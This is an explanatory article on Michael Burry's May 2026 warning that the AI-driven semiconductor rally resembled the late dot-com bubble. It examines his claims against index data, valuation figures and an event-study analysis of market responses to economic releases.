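# Michael Burry's May 2026 warning that the AI stock market resembled the last months of the dot-com bubble

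## What Burry wrote in May 2026

On Friday 8 May 2026, the American investor Michael Burry published a short post comparing the US stock market, then at a record high, with the final months of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet and technology shares that ended in March 2000. He had just listened to financial coverage on a long drive and described it as "Absolutely non-stop AI", according to Briefs' *Michael Burry Says The AI Rally Is Starting To Look Like 1999* (2026). He wrote that news about jobs or consumer confidence no longer moved share prices. His explanation, quoted by Business Today (2026), was that "They are going straight up because they have been going straight up." He said the rise rested on "a two letter thesis that everyone thinks they understand" and that it felt like "the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble".

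In a second post two days later, Burry told readers to cut back on technology stocks and to sell nearly all of any holding whose price was going "parabolic", traders' slang for rising at an accelerating rate. Several outlets treated the two posts as one, which has made both his prediction and his advice less clear.

Burry trained as a doctor but gave up a hospital residency to run a hedge fund, Scion Capital. In 2005 he began to focus on risky US home loans, and he went on to buy credit default swaps, which work like insurance, on bonds that pooled these loans. Some of his clients tried to withdraw their money while he waited. When the loans went bad, he made about $100 million for himself and more than $700 million for the clients who remained. Michael Lewis told the story in *The Big Short* (2010), which became a film in 2015. In November 2025 Burry closed a later fund, Scion Asset Management,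 to outside money and started a Substack newsletter called Cassandra Unchained, after the woman in Greek myth who foresaw disasters but was never believed. The newsletter had more than 200,000 subscribers, according to Phillips (2026) in *The Scene of the Bloody Car Crash, Minutes Before It Happens*, and tens of thousands of them paid, according to *Cassandra Unchained*, its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter.

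Burry had been writing about an AI bubble since his newsletter's first days. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent*, reported on an opening post about "supply-side gluttony" that likened Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to Cisco, the network-equipment company that was a favorite of investors in the late 1990s. In May 2026, Burry added that he thought the bubble's end was close.

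### The market terms

A stock index is a number that tracks the prices of a list of shares. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, the Nasdaq Composite covers nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, and the Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on that exchange. Burry relied on the PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index, or SOX, for his comparison with 2000. It tracks 30 chip companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom, Intel, Micron and TSMC, and larger companies count for more.

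Investors can't buy an index directly, but they can buy shares in an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which holds a basket of stocks, often copying an index, and trades like a company's stock. QQQ tracks the Nasdaq-100. The iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX) holds chip stocks, but its holdings and weights differ from those of the SOX index. Burry used the SOX for his historical charts and bet against SOXX.

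A short position is a bet that a price will fall. The investor borrows shares, sells them, and later buys them back to return them. If the price drops from $100 to $70 in between, the investor makes $30 per share. If it rises to $250, the investor loses $150 per share, and there is no limit to the possible loss. A put option, which limits the loss to what the buyer paid for it, gives its holder the right to sell at a fixed price, called the strike, until a set date. Someone who pays $5 for the right to sell a share at $100 makes $25 if the price ends at $70, and loses only the $5 if the price stays above $100.

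A price-earnings ratio (P/E) divides the price of a share by the company's yearly profit per share. At a price of $100 and a yearly profit of $4 per share, the ratio is 25, so a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of annual profit. The price-to-sales ratio uses revenue instead of profit, so it doesn't reflect how much of its revenue a company keeps.

In a bubble, prices rise far above anything the companies' future profits could justify, and they keep rising because buyers expect to sell to somebody else at a higher price. Burry's line about prices going up because they have been going up describes the second part of that definition almost exactly. People disagree about the first part because nobody knows what the future profits will be.

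### The dot-com bubble

From the middle of 1995 to early 2000, the Nasdaq Composite rose about fivefold as investors bought shares in anything connected with the internet, including companies that had never made a profit. The climb was steepest near the end. The index closed at its high on 10 March 2000, and by October 2002 it had lost roughly 78%. Cisco was a profitable company with real customers, and the internet became about as important as its enthusiasts had expected, but Cisco's shares still fell about 89% from peak to low, by Phillips's figures. Burry can therefore liken Nvidia to Cisco without claiming that Nvidia is a fraud or that AI is a fad, because even a sound company's shares can be priced far too high.

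### The posts in order

Burry developed the warning over a week. Most of the posts are for paying subscribers, so the public can read only their opening paragraphs on Substack and the passages reporters have quoted.

On Monday 4 May Burry wrote about SOXX, which had just had its best month on record. Malik (2026) quoted him in *Michael Burry Makes Strong Bet On Big Tech, Semis Falling In 2027*: "Even the logarithmic chart looks stretched." A logarithmic chart gives equal percentage gains equal height, so steady growth shows up as a straight line. A price that looks stretched even on that scale has been rising faster than its long-run rate. Burry said he was happy to be short "every single one of those names" in the fund, and he disclosed put options on SOXX, QQQ and Nvidia. He forecast that over the next four years Nvidia's growth would shrink to almost nothing and its gross margin, the share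 of revenue left after the direct cost of making the chips, would fall by 15 percentage points. Bloomberg's *Burry Discloses Puts On Nvidia And Palantir After Bubble Warning* had already reported Scion's put options on Nvidia before Scion closed.

In the free opening of the next day's post, *Trading Post Tuesday May 5, 2026*, Burry (2026) noted that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100 had closed at record highs, "barely missing a beat", on the day the US government announced an end to its offensive operations against Iran. The Nasdaq-100 was trading at a record 6.73 times its companies' sales, which he found remarkable because the software companies that usually have the highest price-to-sales ratios were down. He also explained a new short position in Palantir, a data-analysis company whose shares had dropped after it reported its results. He argued that Palantir was growing more slowly than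 business use of AI as a whole, and he read this as an early sign that the most advanced AI models were entering its market.

Coverage of the May warning tends to leave out that last argument, which affects how the rest should be read. Burry was disputing what investors infer about who will earn money from AI, and how much, not whether the technology works. Jain (2026) reported in *Michael Burry Warns SaaS Firms Are Downplaying AI Revenue Risks* that Burry told subscribers on 15 May that software companies were playing down the threat AI posed to their revenue. He also complained that investors followed AI stories and rising prices without a deep understanding of the businesses they owned. His phrase "two letter thesis that everyone thinks they understand" expresses the same complaint.

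On Wednesday 6 May, Burry overlaid the path of the SOX semiconductor index from 1996 to 2000 on its path since 2022. He wrote that the two were closer in "pattern and level" than the numbers alone would suggest (Jain, 2026, *Michael Burry Adds To NVDA, QQQ Puts*). That week he also shared an analysis by the brokerage BTIG comparing the one-year gains of the Nasdaq-100's ten best performers with those of the ten best before March 2000, according to SarkariForms' *'The market has jumped the shark'*, a repost of a Business Insider report.

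On 8 May, Burry posted about a long drive. The public knows the post's wording through press reports, which differ on the sentence after "Absolutely non-stop AI". Briefs has "Nobody is talking about anything else all day." The Miami Herald's *Michael Burry has a blunt message on the stock market for 2026* has "No one is discussing anything else throughout the day," which reads like a paraphrase put in quotation marks. The meaning is the same in both. The post again compared the recent climb of the SOX, by then up about 65% for the year, with the run-up to March 2000. None of these reports quotes any advice to sell from the post.

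The advice is in the next post, *Short Thoughts May 10, 2026* (Burry, 2026), which Substack dates 11 May. In the free part, Burry begins with his own reputation. He retells the fable of the boy who cried wolf and points out that in the end there was a wolf. He complains that he has become "a meme for the number of times I have called a crash", and says that on most of those occasions he had made no prediction and reporters had misread his fund's regulatory filings. He adds that he has kept most of his portfolio in ordinary shares for almost his whole career, apart from "that one big short in 2005-2008". The free text ends with the line "Today however, I am telling".

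SarkariForms quotes Burry as continuing, "I am calling something. The market has jumped the shark." The expression comes from a 1977 episode of the American sitcom *Happy Days* in which the hero, on water skis, jumps over a shark. People later saw the scene as the moment the show passed its best. Applied to a market, the expression means that the peak has arrived.

The date of Burry's post is fairly firm, although secondary accounts are vague about it and Phillips says only "early May". The Business Insider report places the phrase in a post from early on Monday 11 May. It also quotes "Today, however, I am telling" from that post, which matches the last free-to-read line of "Short Thoughts". Moneywise's *'The market has jumped the shark'* also gives 11 May. Other outlets say Sunday, probably because Burry lives in California, where a post published late on Sunday evening would have reached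 New York early on Monday.

Several reports quote Burry's words "The NASDAQ 100, complete reversal." *Michael Burry Warns Of A Complete Reversal Of Nasdaq 100* (Jain, 2026) treats them as a forecast for the index. According to Business Insider, Burry showed charts of the complete reversals that followed the 1929 and dot-com peaks, and marked each peak "You are here." That is also a forecast, but a looser one, because the two charts imply falls of different sizes and speeds. The quotations contain no price target. Burry named the conflict with Iran, the jump in oil prices and trouble spreading through private credit (lending by investment funds, outside the banks) as possible triggers.

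Burry's remarks also give no date, and they vary on how soon a crash might come. He called the market "the scene of the bloody car crash, minutes before it happens". But in the same post, as Index.vn quoted it, he allowed that the party might go on for "another week, month, three months or year". Readers who hold him to "minutes" will judge the warning differently from those who allow him a year. If he meant the year as a limit, which is uncertain, it runs to May 2027.

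Burry advised readers to scale back their exposure to technology and "reduce positions almost entirely" in any stock going parabolic, according to Briefs' *Michael Burry Is Shorting AI Stocks But Tells Investors To Stay Out* (2026). "Reject greed", he wrote. He warned that anyone still holding such a stock was "betting on one's own ability to jump off at or near the top". He said he held a large short position but advised readers against copying it.

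### How the two posts became one

Within days, the press had merged these texts. Tully (2026), in *Michael Burry, Paul Tudor Jones, and a Nobel-winner all see the same*, attributed both "jumped the shark" and "the last months of the 1999-2000 bubble" to a single new post. Moneywise's *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry says markets are feeling like* combined long quotations from 8 May and 11 May as though Burry had written them at the same time. The other Moneywise article changed the advice, telling readers that Burry wanted them to consider cutting "red-hot chip stocks" almost entirely.

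Burry compared the market to 1999–2000 on 8 May, but his advice to sell came later and singled out stocks with parabolic price charts, whatever their industry. The common account wrongly has him telling people on 8 May to dump AI chip stocks. The mistake is understandable, because many of the steepest charts that week belonged to chip companies, and Burry had said on 4 May that he was happy to be short every stock in SOXX, though that remark was about his own bets. He advised selling nearly all of any parabolic stock and trimming technology stocks in general, so a chip stock that had been flat since January fell under the milder advice to trim.

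The SOX is a fair measure for judging Burry's 8 May comparison because he used that index to make it. It is a rough measure for judging his advice, which applied to whichever stocks were parabolic on 10 May. How steep a climb counts as parabolic is open to interpretation, so two honest readers could list different stocks.

In May, Burry wrote "The end of… this… is nigh," which could also be confused with a line from a later post. In July, Ponsi (2026) quoted the later line, "The end is nigh", in *The End Is Nigh?*. It comes from a new warning about AI infrastructure and chip stocks.

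### Four claims to test

Much of Burry's writing describes how the market feels, and no evidence can settle whether a market feels like 1999. But he also made four factual claims.

1. Share prices ignore economic news. This is the plain sense of the 8 May post, and it comes in two strengths. Read strictly, it means that figures on jobs, inflation or consumer confidence no longer move the market at all. A milder reading is that they still matter but that AI drowns them out. The milder version may be true without being a sign of madness: if a few technology companies earn most of the growth in profits, and earn it from one another's spending on data centers, their shares have little reason to follow the mood of American shoppers.

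2. Prices are tracing the pattern of 1999–2000. Here Burry relies on the chart of 6 May, the BTIG figures and the charts marked "You are here". Two separate matters hide in this claim. One is whether the climb really was as fast and as large as the earlier one, which is arithmetic, though the answer can depend on where each line starts. The other is whether a climb of that shape says anything about what comes next. A chart of the dot-com years looks ominous because everybody knows how it ended. Steep climbs that ended mildly seldom make it into such comparisons.

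3. Valuations are extreme. The record price-to-sales ratio in the 5 May post is the clearest instance. The choice of measure matters a great deal here, because a company whose profits are growing quickly can look dear against its past sales and ordinary against its expected profits. Tully gives the reason for distrusting the comforting measures: when profits are unusually high, an ordinary P/E comes out low and makes expensive shares look reasonable.

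4. The demand for AI chips is weaker than it looks. The 8 May post barely touches on this, but Burry's case depends on it. He had argued it since November 2025, and his forecast for Nvidia's margins on 4 May assumes it. The fullest statement came two weeks after the warning. Burry (2026), in *The Heretic’s Guide to AI’s Stars Part III*, a post of 22 May with a free opening, grants that Nvidia "is benefitting from strong demand". But the company sells to a small group of buyers, he says, and a phase of training and benchmarking AI models, "that will not last", distorts what those buyers order. He compares the effect to a bullwhip, the supply-chain term for the way a modest change in what final customers want turns into larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. In the paid part, according to Stocktwits' *Michael Burry Goes After Nvidia Again*, he added that Nvidia had made commitments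 it could not cancel, worth more than a year of its operating cash flow, which would leave it exposed if orders dropped.

The first three claims concern share prices, and all three could be true even if investors' optimism was justified. If the orders for chips are real and lasting, profits can rise enough to support the prices, and what looked like the last months of a bubble was an early part of a long expansion, when shares were expensive. But the profits that make chip stocks look affordable are temporary if Burry is right about the orders.

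## How chip stocks rose about 65% by 8 May 2026

On 8 May 2026, the day of Burry's long drive, the SOX closed 66.2% above its level at the start of the year, according to the newsletter thruthecycle's *Red Hot SOX* (2026). The index had ended 2025 at 7,083.13, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026), which implies a close of about 11,770 on 8 May. Some reports gave a higher figure because they used the SOXX fund instead of the index. SOXX was up about 72% for the year during trading that day and on course for its best year since 2009, according to Carson Group's *Surging Semiconductors* (2026).

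Almost none of this gain dated from the winter.

### From the March low to the record

Chip stocks ended the first quarter roughly where they began. SMH, a large chip fund run by VanEck, rose 8% in January, slipped in February and lost nearly 6% in March, according to ConvexTrade's *Semiconductors (SMH) in 2026* (2026). On 30 March it touched $362.53, about 3% below its first price of the year. FRED's *PHLX Semiconductor Equal Weighted Net Total Return Index (NASDAQESOXNR)* (2026), an equal-weighted version of the SOX, fell 4.8% that day and rose 6.5% the next.

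After that the index kept rising. On Friday 24 April it was on track for an 18th daily gain in a row, already a record streak, according to Reuters' *US chipmakers hit record highs as Intel turbocharges AI rally* (2026). Allowing for the Good Friday holiday, an 18-session streak ending that day would have begun on 31 March, the day after the low.

The SOX reached a record 9,556.42 on 17 April, according to Titan FX's *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (SOX)*. It first closed above 10,000 on 23 April, at 10,078.57, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026). Malik reported that SOXX gained more than 40% in its record April. In the week to 8 May, the SOX rose more than another 10%. About half of that gain came on the Friday, when the index rose 4.9%, according to the Chinese-language newsletter samuel6788.

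| Date | SOX | Gain since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | – |
| 17 April 2026 | 9,556 | 35% |
| 23 April 2026 | 10,079 | 42% |
| 8 May 2026 | about 11,770 | 66% |

Nearly all of the SOX's gain of about 65% in 2026 came in the 28 trading days after 30 March. The index was probably only a few percent up on the year at the end of March. *SOX index pauses for breath ahead of Nvidia results after massive surge* (Mould, 2026) put its rise from then to mid-May at nearly 60%, which implies a starting level of around 7,500.

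### How the index adds up its members

The SOX is a weighted average of 30 stocks, including those of companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026) sets out the weighting rules. Nasdaq first weights each company by its total market value. Because Nvidia would otherwise dominate the index, Nasdaq then caps the three largest companies at 12%, 10% and 8%, caps every other company at 4%, and spreads the excess over the smaller members. It reapplies the caps each quarter. Between those dates, a stock that outperforms the others gains weight in the index.

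A stock adds roughly its starting weight times its percentage gain to the index. At the end of 2025, Micron, the American memory-chip maker, made up 4.77% of SOXQ, an Invesco fund that tracks the SOX, according to MarketXLS. If Micron doubled, it would add about 4.8 percentage points to the index. Intel wasn't among the fund's five largest holdings, so its weight was at most about 4%. If Intel tripled, a gain of 200%, it would add at most about 8 points. Together the two moves would lift the index by at most about 13 points, a fifth of the actual rise.

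Micron was in fact up 161.7% by 8 May, according to thruthecycle, which raises its contribution to 7.7 points and the pair's to nearly 16. Almost the whole industry rose, not just these two stocks. The other 28 companies contributed the remaining 50 points or so, which means they must have risen by a weighted average of about 55%.

The quarterly reset on 23 March makes the sum less exact. By 24 April Micron was 7.39% of SOXQ, and AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, was 5.33%, down from 7.79% at the new year, according to Stock Analysis' *Invesco PHLX Semiconductor ETF (SOXQ)* (2026). Micron's weight is too high for Nasdaq to have cut it to 4% a month earlier. Micron had probably overtaken AMD as the third-largest company and moved under the 8% cap, while AMD dropped to the 4% one. If so, the reset raised Micron's weight a week before the rally started, and Micron contributed more than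 the sum suggests.

The caps also made the SOX rise faster than the total value of the chip industry, because they limited the weight of Nvidia, which lagged. Nvidia's weight in SOXQ had slipped to 10.82% by 24 April, a month after a reset that allowed it 12%. The two big chip funds showed the same effect. Nvidia made up 17% of SMH and 6% of SOXX, on the December holdings that Ehsan gives, and SMH gained about 32% in April while SOXX gained more than 40%. This slightly complicates a warning about AI stocks, since the company at the center of the AI boom, and of Burry's bets, was holding the average back.

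### What pushed prices up

Investors had plenty of good news about profits. Neuberger Berman's *Is the Semis Surge Sustainable?* reported that 89% of S&P 500 companies had released first-quarter results by 8 May, and that their combined profits were up 27.7% from a year earlier, the fastest growth since late 2021. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which are among the largest buyers of AI chips, beat forecasts by the widest margins. Zhitong's *The global semiconductor sector continues to heat up* (2026) reported on 6 May that big US technology companies had raised their AI investment plans in the same weeks. In April, chip companies' shareholders expected these plans to bring orders.

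Strong forecasts from chip companies also pushed stocks up. Texas Instruments, which makes analog chips that manage power and signals, forecast sales and profits above expectations and rose 16% on 23 April, according to Tiger Newspress' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Rises Above 10,000 Mark*. Intel's revenue forecast lifted the whole index the next day. Carson Group noted that OnSemi, a maker of power chips that few people would call an AI company, said its data-center business had grown more than 30% in a single quarter.

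Neuberger Berman, an asset manager that likes the sector, argues that investors responded so strongly because revenue at AI companies eased their doubts that chip buyers would ever earn their money back. Chip companies could already see their orders well into 2027 before the rally began. The firm's analysts estimated that the annualized revenue of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by April. Neuberger Berman equates this with $1–2 billion of new revenue every week, but that figure is the weekly increase in Anthropic's annualized revenue, not extra cash collected each week.

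The results can explain only part of the rally, because the SOX had already made more than half of its gain for the year by 17 April, before Texas Instruments, Intel or AMD had reported. Investors may have correctly anticipated the results, but expectations drove the first part of the rally.

#### The memory shortage

Micron's shares closed on 8 May at nearly nine times their price a year earlier. They rose 15.5% that day, according to thruthecycle, and 35% over the week, their best week since 2008 according to samuel6788. Micron is one of three companies that make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. AI processors need a lot of it, mostly as high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the processor.

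Memory is close to a commodity, and new factories cost billions of dollars, so when demand jumps, supply can't follow quickly and prices rise. Mould, the investment director of the British broker AJ Bell, reported that all three DRAM makers were talking of two-year contracts for customers who feared running short. Worldwide chip sales reached nearly $800 billion in 2025, and analysts expected $1.3 trillion in 2026. The industry probably couldn't grow by almost two-thirds in a year just by shipping more chips, so a good part of the forecast growth must come from higher prices.

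When chip prices rise, a chip maker's profit grows faster than its sales because most of its costs are fixed. If a factory costs $80 to run and sells $100 of chips, its profit is $20. If the price of the same chips rises by 20%, its profit doubles to $40. In 2025 the companies in the SOX increased their sales by 30% and their net profit by 61%, according to Mould. Profit also falls faster than sales when prices drop. Mould says past chip booms have ended when new supply arrived, when customers who had ordered twice to be sure of getting their chips cancelled, or when device makers redesigned their products to need fewer chips. Burry's bullwhip argument about Nvidia's orders is a version of the double-ordering explanation.

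The shortage's effect on stocks also shows up outside the United States. According to thruthecycle, South Korea's stock market, which includes the other two large DRAM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had risen 77.9% for the year, more than the SOX.

#### Intel and AMD

AI agents changed how investors saw the CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. For most of the AI boom, investors had treated CPUs as outdated. AI models ran on graphics processors, or GPUs, and Nvidia sold nearly all of them. But an agent carrying out a long task runs software, searches files and hands work to other programs, and Neuberger Berman explains that a CPU has to coordinate these steps.

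In early May, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company expected the market for server CPUs to grow by more than 35% a year and reach $120 billion by 2030, according to Carson Group. AMD had previously expected growth of about 18% a year. If growth of 35% leads to $120 billion in 2030, the market was worth about $27 billion in 2025 and would have reached only about $61 billion at the old rate, so AMD had roughly doubled its forecast for the size of the market. Analysts soon expected the company to earn more than $17 a share in 2028, up from $7.32 in 2026. Its shares rose 11.4% on 8 May to close at $455.19, according to edonspace's *Chip Stocks Devour the Entire Market* (2026).

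Intel was also trying to build a business making chips for other companies. On 8 May its shares rose 14% on news of a preliminary agreement to manufacture for Apple, samuel6788 reported. They closed at $124.92. The US government had agreed in August 2025 to buy a stake of about 10% at $20.47 a share, and thruthecycle calculated that taxpayers' $8.9 billion investment had grown to $54.1 billion in under nine months. However, the preliminary agreement was still a long way from producing factory revenue, and Intel's share price had run further ahead of its profits than that of any other company in the SOX.

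#### The Iran war

The fighting with Iran had threatened supplies of oil and of the helium that chip factories use, much of which travels through the Strait of Hormuz. Chip stocks must have benefited as the fighting eased, but the threat had only partly lifted by 8 May. Oil cost about $96 a barrel and the US government was waiting for Iran's answer to a peace proposal, according to Briefing.com's *Semiconductor strength pushes market to fresh records* (2026), and thruthecycle still described the strait as blocked.

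Relief about a war lifts most shares, so the rebound of the whole market gives a rough idea of its effect. Neuberger Berman reports that the S&P 500 had recovered a little over 16% from its March low, and attributes the turn to company results without mentioning the war. Chip stocks usually swing more than the market, but even a swing twice as large would explain a gain of only about 32%, and the SOX rose well over 50% in the same weeks. The 6.5% jump on 31 March, when no large chip company was reporting results, is the best candidate for a daily gain caused by relief about world events.

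#### Buyers who had to buy

Some buying happens automatically when prices rise. A leveraged fund promises its investors a multiple, often two or three times, of an index's daily move. If a fund has $100 of investors' money and $200 of exposure to chip stocks, a 5% rise in those stocks lifts its exposure to $210 and its investors' money to $110. To deliver twice the next day's move, it needs $220 of exposure, so it must buy another $10 of chip stocks. Call options, which give their holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, have a similar effect. A bank that sells a call usually holds some of the shares as protection and buys more as the price rises. When prices fall, these funds and banks sell shares instead.

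Ordinary funds faced a weaker form of the same pressure. Managers who held fewer chip stocks than their benchmark fell behind it every week in April. Neuberger Berman says such funds were forced to sell other shares, including bank stocks, to buy chip stocks, and describes momentum indicators as "at extreme historical levels". In the week after Burry's warning, a chip startup sold $5.5 billion of shares to the public, and investors reportedly asked for 40 times as many shares as were on offer.

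This is the part of the rally that fits Burry's remark about prices going up because they had been going up. Its contribution to the gains is much harder to establish than the effect of a profit forecast. Forced buying could explain the unbroken run of 18 gains, but so could a month of steadily improving news.

### How narrow the rise was

Outside the chip industry the market was having a decent year and nothing more. thruthecycle compared the gains from the start of 2026 to the close on 8 May:

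| Index | Gain |
|---|---|
| SOX | 66.2% |
| PHLX oil service companies | 37.4% |
| S&P 500 information technology | 15.6% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 12.9% |
| S&P 500 communications (includes Alphabet and Meta) | 12.0% |
| S&P 500 | 8.1% |

The technology index rose less than a quarter as much as the SOX, even though it contains Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, AMD and Intel. The two reasons were Nvidia's slower climb and the fall in software stocks, which came as investors worried that AI would take software companies' customers. The same worry was behind Burry's bet against Palantir.

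Chip stocks rose much more than the rest of the market on 8 May. At about 1 p.m. in New York, the SOX was up 4.1% and the S&P 500 0.8%, according to Briefing.com. The equal-weight S&P 500, which counts every company equally and so shows how a typical one is doing, was up 0.3%, and a large fund of software stocks was down 0.5%. By the close, six of the S&P 500's eleven sectors had fallen and the Dow Jones average of 30 big companies was flat, according to edonspace, which concluded that without chip stocks "the market barely moved". Shares in Cloudflare, which sells internet security and delivery services, fell 24% that day even though its results beat expectations. The company had announced that it would cut a fifth of its staff and rebuild its operations around AI tools, samuel6788 reported.

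Neuberger Berman found that 28 companies accounted for half of the S&P 500's return between the end of March and 6 May. This popular statistic is weaker evidence of a narrow rally than it sounds, because the S&P 500 weights companies by size and its 28 largest members make up roughly half of the index. If every share had risen by the same percentage, those 28 would have produced about half the return.

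Banks are better evidence, because analysts had been raising their profit forecasts for them too. Yet financial shares were roughly flat from the start of the earnings season to mid-May, while SOXX rose about 30%. Ten of the eleven sectors reported higher profits than a year before, so profits were improving across most of the economy while investors were bidding up only one part of it. Neuberger Berman attributes part of the banks' weak performance to interest rates and a pending bill on digital currencies. It also says the chip rally had pulled money out of other shares, which is less reassuring than a rise in which new money lifts all shares.

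### Better forecasts or higher multiples

A share's price is its expected profit multiplied by its forward P/E, so a price rise must come from one or both. The SOX's forward P/E changed little between January and May, so investor excitement alone can't explain the rally. Vivek Arya, who covers chip stocks for Bank of America, put the P/E at about 25.6 in late May, roughly the same as at the start of the year and below earlier peaks near 30, according to Benzinga's *The AI Bubble That Isn't* (2026). If the P/E didn't change while prices rose 66%, expected profits also rose by about 66%. If the P/E rose by 5%, that would explain about a tenth of the rally.

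Part of the increase in expected profits came from the passage of time, not from analysts raising their forecasts. A forward P/E uses expected profits for the next twelve months. In January, that period was 2026. By early May, the first four months of 2027 had replaced the first four of 2026, and analysts expected profits to be much higher in 2027. Mould's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. The companies in the SOX traded at 26 times their expected profits for 2026 and 19 times those for 2027, which implies profit growth of about 37% between the two years. Replacing a third of 2026 with a third of 2027 therefore adds about 12% to expected profits. The remaining increase, a little under 50%, would come from higher forecasts, which is still a very large revision for an entire industry in four months.

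Over a longer period, chip stocks rose much faster than profits. HB Wealth's *Is a Bubble Set to Burst in Semis Depends on Earnings Hype* (2026) calculates that the SOX had risen 296% in five years while its companies' profits had risen 84%, so investors were paying more than twice as much for each dollar of past profit as they had in 2021. HB Wealth adds that prices had also risen much faster than profit forecasts. The 84% looks low beside Mould's report that total profits rose 61% in 2025 alone, perhaps because Nvidia dominates a simple total but not an index that caps each company's weight. The multiple of price to profit had already expanded before 2026, and in the spring rally profit forecasts rose as fast as prices without bringing it back down.

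The steady average for the index also covers very different companies. Bank of America compared each one's price, as a multiple of expected 2027 profits, with its five-year average:

| Company | P/E on 2027 profits | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Nvidia | 17.5 | 33.6 |
| Broadcom | 21.7 | 20.5 |
| AMD | 36.3 | 30.2 |
| Intel | 76.7 | 24.9 |

Intel's shares rose mostly because investors were paying three times the usual price for each dollar of its expected profit, based on a turnaround that had barely begun to show in its accounts. Micron's shares had also soared, but its profit forecasts had risen even more, leaving the shares cheaper than normal at 7 times forecast profit. Benzinga takes that as a sign of a bargain. Such a low multiple can also mean that shareholders expect profits to shrink once the shortage ends, as they have after earlier memory booms. In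 that case, investors already shared some of Burry's doubts about how long the orders would last.

This calculation depends on forecasts that assume unusually good conditions. HB Wealth reports that analysts expected chip companies' net income to grow 59% in 2027 on revenue growth of 31%, which requires profit margins to widen by about a fifth. Mould found that analysts were predicting record operating margins for the SOX in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If margins stopped rising, profits in 2027 would grow 31% instead of 59%, and shares that looked fairly priced in May would turn out to have been about 20% more expensive relative to 2027 profits than the forecasts implied.

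## Whether stocks had stopped responding to economic data

Burry based his claim that share prices were no longer responding to the economy largely on one day, Friday 8 May. That morning, the US government released its monthly jobs report and the University of Michigan released its consumer sentiment survey. The S&P 500 closed at a record that afternoon. "Stocks are not up or down because of jobs or consumer sentiment," Burry wrote, according to the Miami Herald.

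The day's trading is weaker evidence than it seems that stocks had stopped responding to economic data. The jobs report was good, the sentiment figure was only slightly worse than the month before, and neither usually moves the stock market much.

### The figures of 8 May

US employers added 115,000 jobs in April and unemployment stayed at 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The consensus forecast was far lower, at 55,000 jobs according to Raghunath's *Michael Burry Warns of Dot-Com Bubble Repeat* (2026), 62,000 according to Fox Business' *US economy added 115,000 jobs in April, beating expectations* (2026), and 67,000 according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Hourly pay rose 0.2%, slightly less than forecast.

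Shareholders tend to like job growth combined with slow wage growth, because more people with jobs means more customers, and slow wage growth gives the Federal Reserve less reason to keep interest rates high. The yield on ten-year government bonds slipped to 4.36% that day. *S&P 500 and Nasdaq notch records, boosted by AI and earnings optimism* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, mentioned the jobs figure alongside AI stocks in explaining the record.

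The sentiment index fell from 49.8 in April to a record low of 48.2, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Consumer Sentiment Falls to Record Low on Inflation Angst* (2026). This was modestly below Briefing.com's consensus of 50.5. The survey's director, Joanne Hsu, called sentiment "essentially unchanged", according to FloorDaily's *Consumer Sentiment Declined 3.2% to 48.2 in May* (2026). Households felt worse about current conditions, mainly because of high prices, and very slightly better about the future. The final figure for May was much lower, at 44.8, according to the University of Michigan's *Consumer confidence falls as gas prices inflation worries climb* (2026), but traders did not yet have it on 8 May.

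The S&P 500 rose 0.84% to 7,398.93. Within it, falling stocks outnumbered rising ones by 1.4 to one.

### How to test the claim

Investors trade on forecasts before a report comes out, so only the difference between the forecast and the actual figure is news to them. Economists therefore test how markets respond with an event study. They measure the change in share prices in a short window around many releases, and fit a line through the results:

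*r* = *β* × *S* + *u*

Here *r* is the percentage change in prices. *S* is the surprise, measured as the actual figure minus the expected one, divided by the typical size (the standard deviation) of past surprises. *β* is the price response to a surprise of typical size, and *u* is everything else that moved prices in the window. If stocks had stopped responding to economic data, *β* would have shrunk toward zero.

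Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, estimated these coefficients as one step in a test of AI forecasting. They used S&P 500 futures, contracts that trade almost around the clock, from five minutes before each release to thirty minutes after it. Their data covered 16 economic indicators from January 2010 to October 2025. These are some of the average responses to a surprise of one standard deviation:

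| Indicator | Change in S&P 500 futures |
|---|---|
| Consumer prices | −0.112% |
| Survey of manufacturers (ISM) | +0.104% |
| Jobs added | +0.049% |
| Producer prices | −0.023% |

Even the largest of these effects is small beside an ordinary day's movement in the index.

The April jobs report showed a gain of 115,000 jobs, 60,000 more than the forecast of 55,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says a monthly change has to reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant at the 90% confidence level, which implies a standard error of about 74,000 jobs. Forecasters can't predict sampling error, so their misses should typically be at least that large. If a typical miss is 75,000, the April surprise was 0.8 standard deviations, and the expected rise in stocks was 0.8 × 0.049%, or about 0.04%. That is 3 points on the S&P 500, which rose 62 points that day. The estimate is rough, partly because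 the sample includes the very large forecasting misses of the pandemic, but an effect three times as large would still explain only about a seventh of the day's gain.

So the S&P 500's rise on 8 May could easily have happened in a market that responded to jobs data exactly as it had for the past 15 years. Such a market could also have risen if the report had been bad.

Nobody could have established by May 2026 that stocks had stopped responding to jobs reports that spring, because one day or even a few months of data can't reveal a change in *β*. Zhao and colleagues used roughly 190 monthly jobs reports to estimate a response of 0.049%, with a standard error of 0.015%. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so it would take about 74 reports, or six years of data, to distinguish a response of that size from zero. For consumer prices, which have a larger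 effect, it would take about 15 months.

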